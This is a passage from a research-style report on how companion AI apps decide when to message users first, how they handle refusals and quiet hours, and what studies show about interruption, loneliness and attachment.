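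Askell and colleagues reject the idea that an unhelpful response is automatically safe, and by the same reasoning a companion's silence has downsides too. They also hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts on its own judgement than when it does what someone has explicitly asked. In their comparison, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions.

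Anthropic counts requests from operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, as instructions. If a companion company tells the model to write to users who go quiet, the check-in is therefore arguably instructed, even though the user never asked for it. The stricter standard for unprompted actions would then not apply in the situation where the user has had the least say.

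## How designers decide whether to send a message, and what a refusal does

A company that wants its companion AI to write to users who go quiet has to decide how likely a user must be to need a message before the AI sends one, and what happens when a user says no. The classic rule for sending comes from office software. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the person, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

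### A threshold for sending

Deciding whether to send a check-in has four possible outcomes, because the user either needs contact or doesn't, and the system either writes or stays silent. The designer gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The values here are invented.

| | User needs contact | User doesn't need contact |
|---|---|---|
| System writes | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| System stays silent | 0.2 | 1.0 |

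Let p be the probability that the user needs contact. The expected values are then

writing = p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.7

silence = p × 0.2 + (1 − p) × 1.0

Writing is better when p × (0.9 − 0.2) is greater than (1 − p) × (1.0 − 0.7). The difference of 0.7 is B, the gain from a needed message, and the difference of 0.3 is C, the loss from an unwanted one. In general, the system should write when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + B)

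This inequality is almost the same as the one in the argument for contacting someone for their own good, except that p is now the chance that the user needs contact instead of the chance that a message would help. B therefore has to be an average over messages to users who need contact, including messages that don't help them.

Only the ratio of C to B matters, so C = 3 and B = 7 also give a threshold of 0.30. The invented detector that was right about 30% of the time falls just below it, because 40 correct flags out of 135 is 0.296. Writing to all 135 people would gain 40 × 7 = 280 and lose 95 × 3 = 285. One more correct flag would reverse the result, and so would lowering C from 3 to 2.9. A designer could easily make that change to C, since nobody has measured it.

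Horvitz expected the values to change with the situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm to someone who is concentrating, so if C doubles to 6 for the user who has put their phone in a drawer, the threshold rises to 6/13, or 0.46. If a person is in a hurry and missing out on help would harm them more, the threshold falls. LookOut's designers could observe some of this by timing how long people spent reading an email before they wanted the calendar, but a companion AI has no comparable way to know that the user has put their phone in a drawer.

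LookOut can also ask first, which adds another threshold. Suppose drafting a report summary unasked gains 10 if the user wants one and loses 10 if they don't, while asking "Shall I draft the summary?" gains 7 if they want one and loses 3 if they don't. The system should then stay silent when the probability that the user wants a draft is below 0.30, ask when it is between 0.30 and 0.70, and write the draft only when it is above 0.70.

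Asking is less useful as a compromise for check-ins, because the question "How are you?" itself interrupts the user. LookOut asked its questions when people were at the screen with the relevant email open, and if they ignored a question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. But a notification from a companion may stay on the phone until the user deals with it.

LookOut also let people set the values, or just the two thresholds, so users could decide how much an interruption mattered. Few people would want to type 0.46 into a companion app, but a choice between "only if you're fairly sure" and "whenever you wonder" would have much the same effect.

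### Need, acceptance and bad probabilities

A user can need contact and still not want it. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore estimate two probabilities, the chance that help is needed and the chance that the user would accept it. Their system for task assistants offers help when

chance of acceptance ≥ C / (C + chance of need × B)

B is the cost of failing to give needed help. With C = 3 and B = 7, the threshold is the familiar 0.30 when the user is certain to need help. When the probability of need is 0.296, the threshold rises to 0.59, so the system has to be much more confident that the user will accept the message. If the user who is in bed and would rather nobody asked has a high chance of needing help but a low chance of accepting it, the system would send nothing.

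The formula works less well for a lonely user who welcomes any message. If the chance of acceptance is 0.90 and the chance of need is only 0.05, the threshold is just under 0.90, so the system sends a message. A companion using this rule would contact people who like hearing from it even when it had almost no reason to think they needed anything. Such a message may be acceptable as a greeting, but not as a check-in based on need.

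Both rules also require calibrated probabilities, which means that when the system estimates a 30% chance that a user needs help, the user needs it about 30% of the time. Fu and colleagues tested three thresholds without the rest of their system on ProactiveBench, a test built from records of people coding, writing and going about daily life. They scored each by F1, which combines the share of offers that people wanted with the share of needs the system met. A plain cutoff of 0.5 scored 80.7%. The threshold that took need into account scored 70.3%, and one based on costs alone scored 46.8% because it missed more than 60% of the times people needed help. The team thinks the plain cutoff did best because the estimates of need were poorly calibrated.

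The complete system, with a model trained to give better probabilities, reached 86.6%. About 23% of its offers were still unwanted, compared with about half for two earlier models trained for this kind of work. Three language models judged what people would have wanted, and their judgments matched those of human volunteers on 89% of a sample. A companion's estimates of need are likely to be worse than those of a coding assistant, which can detect that a program has crashed. Until a developer has checked its estimates against what users later report, a simple cutoff may be safer than a more complex formula.

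### Repeats, different people and the word no

Horvitz's rule treats each message as if it were the only one, but a fourth unanswered "How are you?" is worse than the first. If C starts at 3 and doubles with every unanswered message, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.46 and then to 0.63. If C stays at 3, the system will keep writing as long as its estimate of need is above 0.30, and the user's silence gives it little reason to lower that estimate.

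WaifuStack's *Proactive AI*, a post by the makers of a Telegram role-play bot called Suzune, reports that users loved the bot's first unprompted messages but were annoyed within a week. The developers say that satisfaction rose after they cut the rate by about 60%, but they don't say how they measured satisfaction.

The rule also needs a separate C for each person. Suppose half of a companion's users barely mind an unwanted message (C = 1) and half mind it a great deal (C = 5). With B at 7, their thresholds are 0.125 and 0.42, so among users flagged at 0.296, the system should write only to those who barely mind. If the designer uses the average C of 3 for everyone, the system will write to none of them, and if the designer uses 2.9, it will write to all of them, so either value gives the wrong decision for half the users.

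Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, try to learn such differences. They sort people's preferences about unprompted assistance into timing, areas of life, how much the assistant may do on its own, style, and how these should change with the situation. They trained a small model on about 100,000 reactions from simulated people, then adjusted it on the user's device using simple feedback. In a study with 34 real participants, satisfaction, trust and comfort rose as the assistant adapted. The study used scenarios for a phone assistant, so it offers only indirect evidence about companions.

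A system that learns from feedback has to make mistakes with a person to learn about them. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people ignored or switched off proactive features after repeated bad experiences. A user who hates being contacted might leave before the system learns that, so it is quicker to ask them on the first day whether they want messages.

The rule's most serious gap is in how it handles refusals. A designer might represent "Please don't message me this week" as a very high cost, say C = 50. The threshold is then 50/57, or 0.88, so the system will still write if it is 90% sure that the user needs contact. Raising C doesn't solve this, because C / (C + B) is below 1 for any finite C as long as a needed message has some value (B > 0). A sufficiently confident system can therefore always override the user. To treat the refusal as a limit, the program has to check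 for it before it calculates anything. If the company wants an exception for signs of suicide, it should write that exception into the limit instead of relying on a high probability to trigger the message.

### Who has the final say

Many systems don't calculate a threshold and instead ask a language model whether to send a message. *Proactive Agent* (2024), the paper that introduced ProactiveBench, reported that most models helped when people needed it but also frequently offered unnecessary help, even when instructed to give only essential assistance.

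Newer models had a similar problem. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small separate program, trained on records of computer activity, to decide when to call the language model and identify the relevant files or pages. F1 improved for all 14 language models, by 16.7 points on average. On its own, Qwen3-8B offered help nearly all the time, so it met 99% of needs, but only 15% of its offers were right. With the separate program, 57% were right and it still met 97% of needs.

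That result supports separate triggers less strongly than it appears to, because average F1 was only 3.2 points lower when the team kept the rest of the setup and let the language model respond to every event. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from other parts of the setup, such as the better choice of context. The trigger was also trained on desktop tasks, and no equivalent data exist for deciding when a silent person would like to hear from a companion.

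A separate check can still be worthwhile because it is reliable. In the code that Feng and colleagues read, Miru's model can propose a message, but the program can block it. Sentient's code applies score thresholds and holds notifications during quiet hours, and N.E.K.O pauses contact after the user says goodbye. GAIA's prompt tells the model to end an obsolete background run without notifying anyone, but no code enforces this. By default, dylan-heartbeat sends a message unless the model outputs a no-action marker.

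The explanation for an unwanted message therefore depends on the system. In Miru or Sentient, the developer's checks didn't cover the situation. In GAIA, the model didn't follow an instruction. In dylan-heartbeat, nothing may have gone wrong, since sending is the default. The recipient can't tell these apart, so Feng and colleagues want developers to say which behaviours are enforced in code, which are only instructions to the model, and which are defaults. They also recommend that a system send nothing unless the model has explicitly decided to write.

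WaifuStack's published code shows how easily a developer can reverse that default. The program asks the model whether the character would naturally write now, and stops only if the reply is exactly "[SKIP]". A reply such as "[SKIP], she's probably asleep" would still trigger another call, which writes a message. The question is also about the character's wishes, not the user's needs. In the post's example, a character skips a message because she is "still mad", a feeling the agent simulates.

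The developers say the model skips 40–60% of the messages that the other rules would allow. But the state file they show records sent messages, not skips. Unless another part of the program stores them, a skip may hold back a message only until the next run. If the model had an independent 50% chance of skipping each time, the chance of four skips in a row would be about 6%.

Enforcing a rule in code makes it dependable, but the rule may still be a poor one. Miru checks for recent activity, but that check doesn't cover whether the user has asked for quiet. Sentient defers a message instead of cancelling it, so a sympathetic note written at midnight could arrive at breakfast, when it may no longer fit. Even when a rule binds the model, whoever runs the software can usually bypass it. Iris calls its boundaries hard constraints, yet its documentation gives administrators a command that skips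 them for testing.

### What "not now" becomes

When a companion asks how a user's hard week ended, the user may reply "not now". Feng and colleagues found that systems handle such refusals in four quite different ways.

If a user declines a mini-game, N.E.K.O's code lengthens the wait before the next invitation. This is predictable, but it covers only invitations to games, and every refusal is temporary, so a user who never wants to play would have to keep declining.

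In Leon, a model judges whether the user's reply was a refusal. If so, the program makes similar suggestions less often and waits longer between them. This lasting effect helps users who don't want to repeat themselves, but it depends on how the model interprets the reply. "Not now" might mean "not this evening" or be a polite way of saying "never." If the model reads it too strongly, the user loses suggestions they wanted and may not notice.

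GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined. This could work well because a capable model can recognise "shall I start on the summary?" and "want a draft?" as the same offer, which a simple code rule would miss. It works only if the earlier refusal is in the model's context and the model follows the instruction.

Miru saves the user's responses to earlier outreach in its record of the relationship. The researchers found no code that shows this record to the user. Miru might record "not now" as a sign that the user wants more space, which would help. But it might instead record it as a sign that the user hides their feelings, and a model that reads this later could try harder. Miru's prompt also lists an unanswered message as a reason for a light greeting, so even ignoring the companion can lead to more contact. How often this happens is unknown.

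WaifuStack describes no step for refusals. Its waiting periods depend on the number of messages characters send and the hours since the last interaction, so "stop writing to me" appears to count as an interaction like any other. Two of the conditions for a follow-up are at least three recent messages and one to three hours of silence, so someone who argues with a character over several messages and then leaves would meet both.

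Designers can combine the strengths of these designs by using a model to recognize that "ugh, leave it" is a refusal and code to remember it. The companion could reply, "Shall I stay quiet tonight, this week, or until you write?", and the program could store the answer as a rule. If the user doesn't answer, the companion should stay quiet until the user writes, because the user can do that at any time. Feng and colleagues likewise want frameworks to store refusals as configured rules instead of prompt instructions.

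### Quiet hours, caps and closeness

Most companion AIs limit unprompted messages. Some limits give the user control over contact, while others only keep messages infrequent enough that people don't complain. A limit protects autonomy if the user sets it, code enforces it, and it lasts until the user changes it.

WaifuStack lists its settings in unusual detail. A character can write first only after eight hours of silence, and only if the bot's affinity score, which measures how close the relationship is, is at least 6 out of 10. If the score is 8 or higher, the wait drops to four hours. Each character can do this once every 24 hours, and each user can get up to four such messages a day across all characters. A separate limit allows two follow-ups a day after interrupted conversations. The bot sends none of these messages between midnight and 7 a.m.

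Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deco*, built a phone companion based on an object the user already loves, such as a plush toy. Users choose how often it sends unprompted messages. The companion sends them only when its simulated mood is positive or neutral, so that it doesn't become a nuisance that demands attention.

| Control | Who sets it | What it does for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours in Iris | User | Protects autonomy during those hours |
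| Quiet hours in WaifuStack | Developer | Protects sleep, for people who sleep at those times |
| Do not disturb in Iris | User | Protects autonomy until the user turns it off |
| Daily caps in WaifuStack | Developer | Limits annoyance |
| Message frequency in Deco | User | Protects autonomy, if the user can choose zero |
| Simulated-mood rule in Deco | Developer | Reduces pressure to comfort the agent |
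| Shorter waits for closer relationships in WaifuStack | Developer, through a score | Increases contact |

Either the user or the developer can set some controls, such as quiet hours. Users who set their own are deciding how they want to spend their evening, whereas a developer has to guess when people sleep. The makers of Suzune added quiet hours after a character messaged someone at four in the morning. This was clearly an improvement, but it does little for a nurse who works nights and sleeps during the day.

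Caps leave even more to the developer. If the user with the unfinished report had a close enough relationship with one Suzune character, the settings would permit a follow-up on the first evening and a message on each of the next three days, for a total of four. Meta's limit of a single follow-up to someone who doesn't reply is much stricter, but the company chose that limit too. A cap can make a refusal matter less, which has some value, but it doesn't give the user a way to refuse.

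Shorter waits for closer relationships are the hardest to defend. The developers reason that a best friend texts sooner than a colleague, which is often true. But a close friend has usually learned when to leave someone alone, whereas the affinity score rises with what the developers count as meaningful interactions. A user can be fond of a character without having agreed to let it write after four hours. The rule also gives the most attached users the least time between messages, and they may find it hardest to ignore one.

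Deco's rule about mood addresses a real problem, but it applies only to unprompted messages. A participant who mentioned feeling dizzy found that her companion's mood dropped too, and she ended up managing it. Another felt guilty at seeing her plush toy alone on the bed. She told herself it was only an object, but a lonely entry in the companion's diary ("she didn't come find me today") made the guilt harder to dismiss. The rule didn't cover the low mood in the chat or the diary entry. Jiang and colleagues tested the whole app with 25 people in a laboratory and 17 of them at home for a week, and average wellbeing at home rose from 2.65 to 3.01. They had no control group and didn't test the frequency setting separately.

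Even a system with good user controls can leave gaps. Iris lets users silence it for an hour, four hours, until the next day or indefinitely. But it sends unprompted messages by default, so a user who never opens the settings receives them without having agreed to them. The documentation recommends quiet hours, which code enforces, for users who get messages at bad times. If they get too many messages, it recommends written guidance such as "give me space between check-ins", which the model interprets but code does not enforce. Users can therefore reliably control when Iris writes and can turn the messages off completely, but no setting guarantees fewer of them.

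Firm controls do have drawbacks. Do-not-disturb also blocks messages the user would have been glad to get, and people forget they have turned it on. Written guidance can include instructions such as "check on me after therapy, but not if I sound fine", which no switch can express. It is reasonable to let the model use judgement within limits the user has set, so that its mistakes are mostly failures to send messages the user wanted.

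### Do agents remember how people want to be contacted?

A preference stored in a prompt or a memory file has an effect only if the system retrieves it at the right moment. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with a benchmark called MemPABench. Its four simulated users are disguised versions of television characters. Each has preferences on 14 matters, such as tone, confirmation before acting and unprompted contact, and these can differ between work and personal life. Over 99 sessions covering four months, the users react to what the assistant does but never state a preference as a setting. Five of each user's preferences change during that time.

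The table gives averages over four language models. Random choice would get 45.2% of the preferences right.

| Memory system | Right preference | Right in both work and personal life | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| A file the model reads in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
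| Model told the preference | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The middle column covers only preferences that differ between the two settings. Three of the four memory systems did about as well as no memory. They search for stored material that resembles the user's latest message, which mostly returns the topics of earlier sessions. The researchers inspected the model's context and found a usable preference in 7 of 334 cases with these systems and in 60 of 111 with the file.

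In one example, a simulated user had objected at work to an unrequested reminder. All four systems had stored the objection, but only the file showed it to the model, which then chose a low level of outreach. With the other three systems, the model chose a high level. One of those three retrieved the reminder but not the complaint about it.

The file had a different weakness. It helped the model keep up with changes, but in about 27% of the cases where preferences differed, the model carried a preference from one setting over to the other. A companion with this fault might take "don't message me while I'm finishing this report" as a wish for silence in general, which at least errs toward leaving the user alone. But it might also take a request for check-ins during one bad month as permission to continue them for years.

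These scores cover all 14 preferences together, so they don't measure how often agents forget a request about contact specifically. Agents might also retain an explicit "stop writing to me" more easily than these users' indirect reactions. The near-perfect scores in the last row show that the model nearly always chooses the right setting when it is given the preference. However, for five settings, such as brief answers, Li and colleagues found that the model's behaviour matched its own correct choice only 60% of the time.

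This is a problem for GAIA's approach to refusals, which needs both steps to work. If a program stores "no messages until Monday" as a date and checks it against the clock, the model doesn't need to remember anything.

### Records the user can open and correct

If a note about the user influences whether the companion writes, the user needs a way to find the note. Feng and colleagues propose "protective visibility", the principle that users should always be able to inspect and correct records about themselves, including the system's inferences, later revisions, and what a request to forget something actually removes. The same applies to actions that reach beyond the relationship, such as public posts, purchases and messages to other people.

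The proposal doesn't require everything to be visible, partly because some interviewees chose not to look. The woman who gave her companion an email account could leave its letters unread, but the fact that it is sending messages to real people would have to remain open to inspection.

The agent's private writing will often be hard to separate from records about the user. A companion's diary might include the line "She ignored me again today," which is also a claim about the user and may be false. Designers should treat such a line according to its content and effects, whatever the file is called. If the program feeds the line back to the model the next time it decides whether to message the user, the user should be able to see the line and delete it.

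Iris already does part of this. Its log records each decision, the model's stated reason, and a snapshot of the information the model considered. The user with the hard week could discover that a check-in was based on an old entry saying they withdraw under pressure. The snapshot is more dependable than the stated reason, which may not be what produced the decision. The documentation suggests using the log to adjust the written guidance, but correcting the entry itself would be better, because adding guidance leaves a false entry in place.

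Inspection also takes effort, and reading that software has classed you as cold or withdrawn can be unpleasant. Feng and colleagues cite research in which owners of smart speakers made little use of mute buttons and recording histories. A log on a settings page will probably get little use too. A link under the check-in itself, marked "Why did I get this?", would reach people when they care. It could show the remark about the hard week and the three days of silence, with one button to say the guess was wrong and another to stop such messages.

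## What studies of unprompted messages have found

Studies of real messages could supply the costs and benefits that a threshold for sending check-ins depends on, but most have measured something easier.

Four outcomes are easy to confuse: whether people reply, feel interrupted, feel better, or come to depend on the system. A high reply rate is compatible with nearly any result on the other three. For example, if the user with the unfinished report gets a check-in on the third day, they might answer "fine, thanks" out of politeness while wishing it hadn't come. They might also ignore the message and be glad it came. Or they might reply, cheer up and not mind the interruption, yet be less likely to call a friend six months later.

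### Replies, and what ignoring means

Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026), in *Having Lunch Now*, describe in unusual detail how people answer a system that writes first. In October 2024 they gave 12 graduate students, 11 in computer science and one in physics, a coaching agent called PITCH for 14 days. PITCH ran on GPT-4 inside the workplace chat app Slack. It messaged students at times they had chosen, asking each morning about the day's plans and each evening how they had gone. Every student used two versions for a week each, in random order. One kept the same general goal every day, and the other rotated through narrower goals such as mindfulness or undisturbed work.

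This produced 336 conversations. The researchers sorted the students' behaviour into 17 types, and a turn could count as more than one. The table shows the average share of turns in a conversation that fell into each main type.

| Response | All | Same goal | Rotating goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a message | 24.0% | 24.8% | 23.2% |
| Planning | 21.5% | 23.2% | 19.7% |
| Reporting progress | 18.4% | 21.3% | 15.5% |
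| Explaining their situation | 12.3% | 14.3% | 10.2% |
| Reflecting on the day | 11.2% | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| Accepting a suggestion | 8.6% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusing | 2.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

The 24.0% covers cases the researchers labelled because a student did not respond to a message that was clearly not meant to be the last. It is not the share of students who ignored PITCH or the share of its check-ins that went unanswered. By a different count, students left PITCH's final message unanswered in 109 of the 336 conversations, or 32.4%.

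PITCH also replied to every message, so users could end an exchange only by not answering. One student typed "Bye" twice and got a new farewell each time. Some users who ignored a message may therefore have only been ending the conversation.

Ignoring a message shows that a person was able to leave it unanswered at that moment, which is part of autonomy. But the student may have been busy, bored or annoyed, or may not have seen the message, and the lack of a reply does not show whether they wanted to be contacted in the first place. Replies are no better as evidence of free choice here, because the students had volunteered out of interest in a productivity agent and received $50 for taking part.

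Refusals were rare but more informative, and 11 of the 12 students refused something at least once. With rotating goals, students accepted and refused more often but ignored messages at almost the same rate, so the response rate alone would not have shown the difference. Students often had good reason to refuse. One with a migraine had to turn down a session of undisturbed work after PITCH had proposed it in four different ways. When another wrote of "being tortured by the course work", PITCH asked whether tasks 5, 6 and 7 were done.

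Abbas and colleagues did not test what happens after someone fails to answer. A better test of autonomy would measure whether the messages then become less frequent, and whether the person keeps the feature on once the payments stop and switching it off takes one tap.

Five of the students also wrote to PITCH outside the scheduled check-ins. One of their messages, "Finished 1.2.4, having lunch now", gave the paper its title. The researchers take such updates as a sign that students felt accountable to the agent. Someone who wants a coach may want that feeling. With a companion, the same habit could be harmless chattiness or the beginning of dependence, and two weeks is too short to tell which. The study analyzed only the conversation logs and had no comparison group without check-ins, so it cannot show whether PITCH made anyone's life better.

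### Interruption and usefulness

*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) showed that people can find a message both annoying and useful. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car in virtual reality. Under one policy, the car's voice announced every event as it happened, such as an approaching emergency vehicle or a later arrival time. Under the other, selective policy, the voice spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, as the researchers had decided in advance based on the importance of the event and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Everyone experienced six events under each policy and rated them from 1 to 7.

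The selective policy cut the average interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14, but it also cut the usefulness rating from 4.51 to 3.71. Passengers still found it more appropriate than the other policy (5.09 against 4.50) and trusted both about equally.

| What the selective policy did | Events | Interruption, always speaking | Interruption, selective | Usefulness, always speaking | Usefulness, selective |
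|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke at once | 1 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 5.88 | 5.93 |
| Waited | 2 | 4.18 | 2.54 | 4.54 | 4.50 |
| Said nothing | 3 | 3.99 | 1.77 | 4.04 | 2.45 |

Waiting removed much of the interruption and barely reduced usefulness, whereas silence removed more of the interruption but lowered usefulness by about 1.6 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because each event had only one treatment under the selective policy. A later arrival time, unlike a pedestrian in the road, may simply be news that can wait 20 seconds.

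In the top row, passengers rated the message as more of an interruption under the selective policy, even though the message and its timing were identical under both policies. Perhaps a voice stands out more when it has been quiet for a while. If so, each message from a companion that rarely writes should have a stronger effect on the user.

Some passengers disliked silence because it left them unsure whether the car had noticed the event. Passengers who initially trusted automated vehicles less were much less favourable to the selective policy. A companion AI's user could be similarly unsure after mentioning a hard week, and might take three days of silence as tact or as a sign that the system had stored nothing.

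*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that runs on smart glasses and a phone. It uses cameras, sound, movement and location to guess what the wearer needs, then offers help such as a bus arrival time or a price comparison. Twenty people, average age 24, rated help the system generated from situations the prototype had captured. Seventy-five per cent found the help unintrusive and 25% were neutral. Eighty-five per cent were satisfied overall, and the same share would use the assistant in daily life.

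None of the 20 participants called the system intrusive, but this is weak evidence that few users would. If 14% of all users found it intrusive, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in 20. The participants had also supplied the project's data, and 90% had never used a proactive assistant before, so novelty may have made their ratings more favorable. They were also judging help generated from a captured situation, which is different from having it arrive during a meal.

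Removing the part of ProAgent that limits when help appears nearly doubled the number of reminders on the display but hardly changed the system's F1 score. The extra reminders interrupted users with almost no benefit.

The findings on delay probably apply to companions. "How did the interview go?" is as good a question at seven in the evening as at two in the afternoon, and a user who is concentrating at two will prefer seven. The usefulness ratings are harder to apply, because a car's announcement gives the passenger a fact they may need, while "How are you?" contains no information. ProAgent's users preferred arrival times and discounts to generic questions about whether they wanted help, which many saw as needless interruptions. Every check-in would fail by that standard, but people don't usually judge a friend's "How are you?" by how much they learn from it.

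Ignoring a companion AI can also feel rude, though its message may be far more welcome than a traffic announcement. Results from cars and assistants therefore can't provide even a rough estimate of the harms and benefits of a check-in, which haven't been measured.

### Whether people feel better

The conference paper *Initiative Prompt by Design* (Wang and Ouyang, 2025) addresses nearly the same question as this report. Wang and Ouyang propose that prompts from a companion AI could reduce loneliness by building emotional attachment, but that the benefit may shrink if people find the prompts intrusive. They expect the second effect to depend on how much people feel in control of what happens to them.

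The paper should not count as evidence for either effect. Its abstract mentions an experiment but gives no participant count or result. The conference accepted it as an "emergent research" paper, which AIS's call for papers, *AMCIS 2025* (2025), lists separately from completed research. Even a clear result would not be about AI making contact first, because these prompts follow the AI's replies within a conversation, after the user has opened the app.

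ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older adults made by Intuition Robotics, is closer to real proactive outreach because it starts conversations and suggests activities without being asked. In 2023 the New York State Office for the Aging, which had given the robot to hundreds of older residents, announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" and said people interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day.

The usage figure comes from the maker's own data and measures engagement, not wellbeing. The loneliness figure comes from a programme that the agency ran with the maker, without a control group. It is also unclear what the 95% refers to. A 95% fall in loneliness scores would be very different from 95% of users saying they felt somewhat less lonely. People who receive a robot because they are lonely would also tend to become somewhat less lonely without one, since some of them will have joined at a low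 point. ElliQ may still be useful, but the 95% figure doesn't show how much of the change was due to the robot, let alone to its speaking first.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial of the wellbeing app Flourish. ("Proactive" here means preventing problems early, not messaging users first.) The researchers randomly assigned 486 US undergraduates to either the app or a waiting list for six weeks. They told students in the app group to use it at least twice a week, and these students used it on about three and a half days a week on average. Each session starts with a question about the student's mood, followed by a conversation with a chatbot named Sunnie and a suggested activity, such as complimenting someone.

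By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). Loneliness fell in both groups, slightly faster among app users. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

These benefits are modest, but they come from a randomised trial, which is stronger evidence than most companions have. However, the comparison group was on a waiting list and knew they were getting nothing, which can make almost any app look good. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. The trial also tested the mood question, the chatbot, the activities, the badges and the weekly report as one package. If the benefit came mainly from complimenting a classmate, a companion that only asks "How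 are you?" would not provide it.

How well AI companions appear to relieve loneliness depends heavily on what researchers compare them with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer. That comparison slightly favoured the human peers because participants had briefly met them in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

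Both results could be right. A companion may be better than a video for a user with nobody to text, but a user with a friend they haven't called recently could benefit more from a check-in that leads them to call than from an hour of sympathetic conversation with software.

### Attachment and dependence

The best evidence on attachment comes from a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated feelings, claimed experiences of their own and gradually disclosed more about themselves, while the less relationship-seeking ones were cold and formal.

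The team randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether they discussed personal topics or UK politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Attachment did not fade in the same way: averaged over the month, people with relationship-seeking versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end they were about six points keener on future AI companionship. Their emotional health was no different, and their social health was 0.04 standard deviations better, too small a difference to distinguish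 from zero.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking". In 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person would show this pattern. When the relationship-seeking style was combined with personal conversations, the estimate rose to one extra person in every 11. The pattern comes from survey answers and is not a diagnosis of addiction, but a company looking only at return visits would take this kind of result for success.

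The effects were also strongest at moderate warmth. The most relationship-seeking version put people off somewhat and produced less attachment than the slightly less relationship-seeking version. An app that sends "I miss you" two minutes after installation may therefore create less dependence than one that is merely kind and attentive.

In the trial, people who discussed personal and emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. A non-randomised comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect. Daily check-ins about people's feelings therefore do not necessarily help them, at least when a general-purpose model does the asking.

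Because people were randomly assigned to versions, the differences between versions are effects of the AI's behaviour. The same is not true of the best-known finding from the earlier trial by OpenAI and MIT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

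None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. According to early coverage, voice reduced loneliness compared with text at low and moderate use, but that effect does not appear in the revised abstract. Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the required five minutes a day.

As in Gallup's survey of young people, AI use could cause loneliness, result from it or do neither. Randomly assigning a voice can't settle this, because heavy use was not randomly assigned. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), Fang said that the direction of cause was still an open question and that future trials could include a group without AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports in its full title that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing through lower human interaction,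 but companionship could predict lower wellbeing without causing it.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 popular assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not detectably change.

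An effect of 0.10 is small and would move a person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. But the effect is causal, and the participants mostly used ChatGPT for work. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had started asking friends, family or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to AI.

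Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither of these two differences was significant when the break ended, and only 442 people answered the follow-up, so both need to be replicated before anyone relies on them much. Autonomy here has its psychological meaning, not control over one's notifications.

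A companion's check-in might displace a conversation with a friend or prompt one, so companions don't necessarily do more damage than other AI tools just because people use them for company. When people give up every AI tool at once, they lose writing help, search answers and late-night chats together, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them.

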